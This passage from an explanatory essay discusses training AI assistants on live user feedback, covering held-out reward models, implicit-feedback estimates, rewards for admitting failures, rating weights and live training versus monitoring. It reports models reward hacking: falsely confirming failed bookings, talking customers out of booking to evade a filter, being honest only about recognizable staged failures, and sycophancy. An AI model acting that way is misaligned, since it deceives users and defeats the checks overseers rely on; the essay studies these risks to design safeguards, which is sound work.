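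Training for retention could plausibly reward dependence, but the evidence is indirect. The study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found worse outcomes among the heaviest users but did not show that heavy use caused them. A company could reduce the risk by asking people whether they achieved what they wanted, and by reviewing a sample of conversations when use is very heavy instead of counting that use as a success.

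### Keeping some feedback out of training

Feedback becomes less useful as a check once a company trains on it, so the company can set some aside. Meta keeps its test conversations separate from its training conversations. It also compares two reward models, one trained on conversations with live users and the other on conversations with its own testers. For version 12, the live-user model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, while the tester model did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed.

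Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the first reward model. They now treat a wide gap between the two reward models' scores as a warning and try to keep either model's preference for a new version below 65%. The next three versions improved engagement again. One failure is weak evidence for that exact limit, but comparing reward models trained on different data takes little work and would suit other products.

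The comparison would not catch an engaging lie, because both of Meta's reward models judge how engaging a reply is. Setting aside ordinary ratings has the same weakness. Suppose a company sets aside 10% of a million turns, and users click a thumb on 0.6% of them, as the Google developers did. The resulting 600 ratings would measure the share of thumbs-downs to within about four percentage points. But those customers can't see a failed booking either, so their ratings improve along with the others when the assistant learns to lie. The set-aside ratings would reveal a model that had learned quirks of its training data, but not one that had learned to fool customers in general.

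To catch the lie, the company has to keep a different kind of evidence out of training, such as payment records, repeat contacts or audits. That is a bigger sacrifice, because these are also the best things to train on. Rewarding an assistant based on the airline's booking record, for example, would strongly encourage it to make real bookings. One compromise is to train on the booking record and keep a later outcome for checking, such as whether the customer boarded the flight. The check would still become a little less reliable each time the company used it to choose between versions.

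Staff can also read complaints and fix the faults they describe, without using the complaints as a training reward. This keeps most of the information in the complaints, but fixes are slower and each depends on somebody understanding the problem. For a large product, the loss of information could be considerable, because nobody can read millions of complaints by hand. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' complaints help models repair their answers.

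### Giving silence a sensible score

Most users never react, and counting their silence as either success or failure distorts the reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose something in between. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to copy that kind of answer. If the chance of liking it is y and the chance of copying a liked answer is t, the chance that a user liked an answer without copying it is

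y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose users like 70% of answers and copy only answers they like. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, there is only a 32% chance that they liked a factual answer they didn't copy. If they copy 5% of the chatty replies they like, the chance that they liked an uncopied reply is 69%, close to the original 70%. For each answer, the method estimates the probability that the user likes it and the probability that they copy it if they do. It then counts an uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in proportion to the chances that the user liked or disliked it.

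The same formula works for complaints. If a system makes errors in 10% of conversations and users report 10% of those errors, a conversation without a complaint has a 9.1% chance of containing an error. The lack of a complaint is very weak evidence of success here, and a company that counts it as success ignores 90% of the errors.

Estimating t is difficult. If users copy 3.5% of replies, they might like 70% and copy 5% of those, or like 5% and copy 70% of those. The copying data alone fit both equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated proportions are right, and they tested it on public ratings, partly hidden to imitate silence. They report more accurate reward models, but live users may be silent for reasons the simulation left out. A company can estimate the reporting rate for complaints with a random audit, which it would have to repeat as training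 changes the model.

A model should also not be able to remove its own failures from the data. Cursor followed this principle when it decided to count broken tool calls as negative examples.

### Rewarding an assistant for admitting failures

Users tend to give low ratings to an assistant that admits a failure, so a company that wants honest admissions has to reward them some other way. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the assistant needed no special reward to learn to admit that no television had 8K, because simulated customers penalized the false claim once they saw the outcome. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since the assistant was describing a product, not admitting its own failure.

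The reward for admitting failure should be neither too small nor too large. Suppose a successful booking earns 1, and a lie about a failed one earns 0.9 if it passes unnoticed and −1 if a check catches it. If the check catches 30% of lies, lying earns 0.33 on average, so an honest admission has to earn more than that. But if an admission earns too much, the assistant may give up to save effort. If each attempt carries a penalty of 0.1 for time and computation and an admission earns 0.35, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 15%. If an admission earns 0.8, the chance has to be above 50%.

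Better checks ease this conflict. If the check catches half of the lies, lying earns −0.05 on average, so even an admission that earns 0 is better. In training, a developer can make the booking tool fail on purpose and so know for certain which reports are true. But the model might learn to recognize staged failures and be honest only about those.

### How much weight ratings should carry

Giving user ratings little weight in training reduces the reward for lies that please users. Nie and colleagues did this for Meta's AI characters, even though their aim was engagement. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, because they found that users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept two of the reactions they tried to predict, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to choose which replies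 the model should imitate. They consider direct reinforcement learning on such reactions an open research problem.

Giving ratings a low weight in the reward can be safer than using them as the whole reward and vetoing detected lies. In the failed booking example, customers rate an honest admission 0.2 and a false confirmation 0.9. If ratings are the whole reward and an accuracy check sets the score of any detected lie to zero, the check has to catch 78% of lies before honesty scores higher. If ratings make up 20% of the reward and the accuracy check makes up the rest, catching 18% is enough, because the honest reply earns most of its score for being accurate. Training may still lead the model to tell lies that the check misses, which would push the catch rate below 18%.

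Replacing users with AI judges is another way to reduce the weight of ratings. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this, since they trace sycophancy to people's preferences and not to faults in how a reward model learns them. But AI judges follow written criteria, which can also reward agreement. An experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that when a rubric counts validating, deferring to or not correcting users as supportive, training can amplify the bias in the model's behaviour. Developers can instead penalize agreement directly, which reduces sycophancy when they can detect agreement reliably. Shapira and colleagues think the more important question is whether developers can do this without losing the other benefits of training on preferences.

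### Stopping a launch when the numbers look good

Expert testers can notice a fault that no metric covers, as some did before the GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI later promised to block launches on such evidence. That promise is based on one case in which the testers were right to be uneasy, and nobody has published how often testers are uneasy about models that turn out to be fine.

Many of the testers' objections could be false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate models have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. They would object to 3 faulty models and 9 or 10 sound ones, so about three-quarters of their objections would be mistaken. Cancelling every model they objected to would be expensive, while delaying each by a week to build a test for the suspected fault would cost much less. OpenAI could have built a sycophancy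 test during such a delay.

Testers can't do this for a company that releases a new version every few hours. Cursor could release more than 30 versions of Composer in a week, and it relies on automated tests to stop bad ones. Such a company could have people examine one version a week and compare it with one from a month earlier, which would also make slow drift easier to see.

### Live training or monitoring only

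Companies that collect user feedback could train on it and repair loopholes as they appear, or they could use it only to monitor the system. Jackson and colleagues favour training, because real customers reveal failures that simulations miss and each attempt at reward hacking "essentially becomes a bug report". They also think training could adapt Composer to particular organizations and kinds of work. Their evidence is a modest improvement in Composer and two loopholes they found and fixed.

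The argument for using feedback only to monitor a model, and not to train it, is that developers can fix a loophole only if someone notices it. Cursor found one of its loopholes because Composer's editing rate fell. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations, the model learned to talk customers out of booking, which was harder to spot. After the visible loopholes are fixed, the model can still learn to exploit the others, so a month without new bug reports could mean either that the model is honest or that its remaining exploits are hard to detect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for paying a fixed wage when part of a job is hard to measure also supports monitoring only.

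Using feedback only for monitoring keeps information that only users have out of training. It also does not remove sycophancy, since GPT-4o was already too flattering before OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and paid raters and AI judges have blind spots too. Managers who watch a complaint count may optimize it by choosing whichever version lowers it. Still, a few such choices a year exert much less pressure than thousands of training updates, and they leave time to investigate.

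The choice depends mostly on whether someone can detect an error before the model gets its reward.

| Task | Can the user check before rating? | Can the company check independently? | Stronger position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that the user runs | Usually | Yes, with tests | Live training |
| Bookings and refunds | If asked later | Yes, from its records | Live training, with the records in the reward |
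| Tax, legal or medical advice | Rarely | Only with expert audits | Monitoring |
| Emotional support and companionship | Often not | Rarely | Monitoring |

A programmer's reaction to code is close to a test of the code, and a company that ignored such reactions would probably build a worse assistant. But security flaws can go unnoticed for months, so ratings are a poor reward for security. Booking and refund tasks suit live training only if the company ties the reward to its records. With end-of-chat ratings alone, they are among the riskiest tasks to train on, because every customer is easy to fool.

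For professional advice, the company can still learn from feedback by sending complaints to experts and training on the experts' corrections. Companionship is the hardest case. Users' feedback is worth considering because they know best whether a conversation comforted them, but someone who is becoming dependent or deluded may be the most satisfied user. Monitoring ratings would not reveal these problems, so the company would have to examine conversations that nobody complained about.
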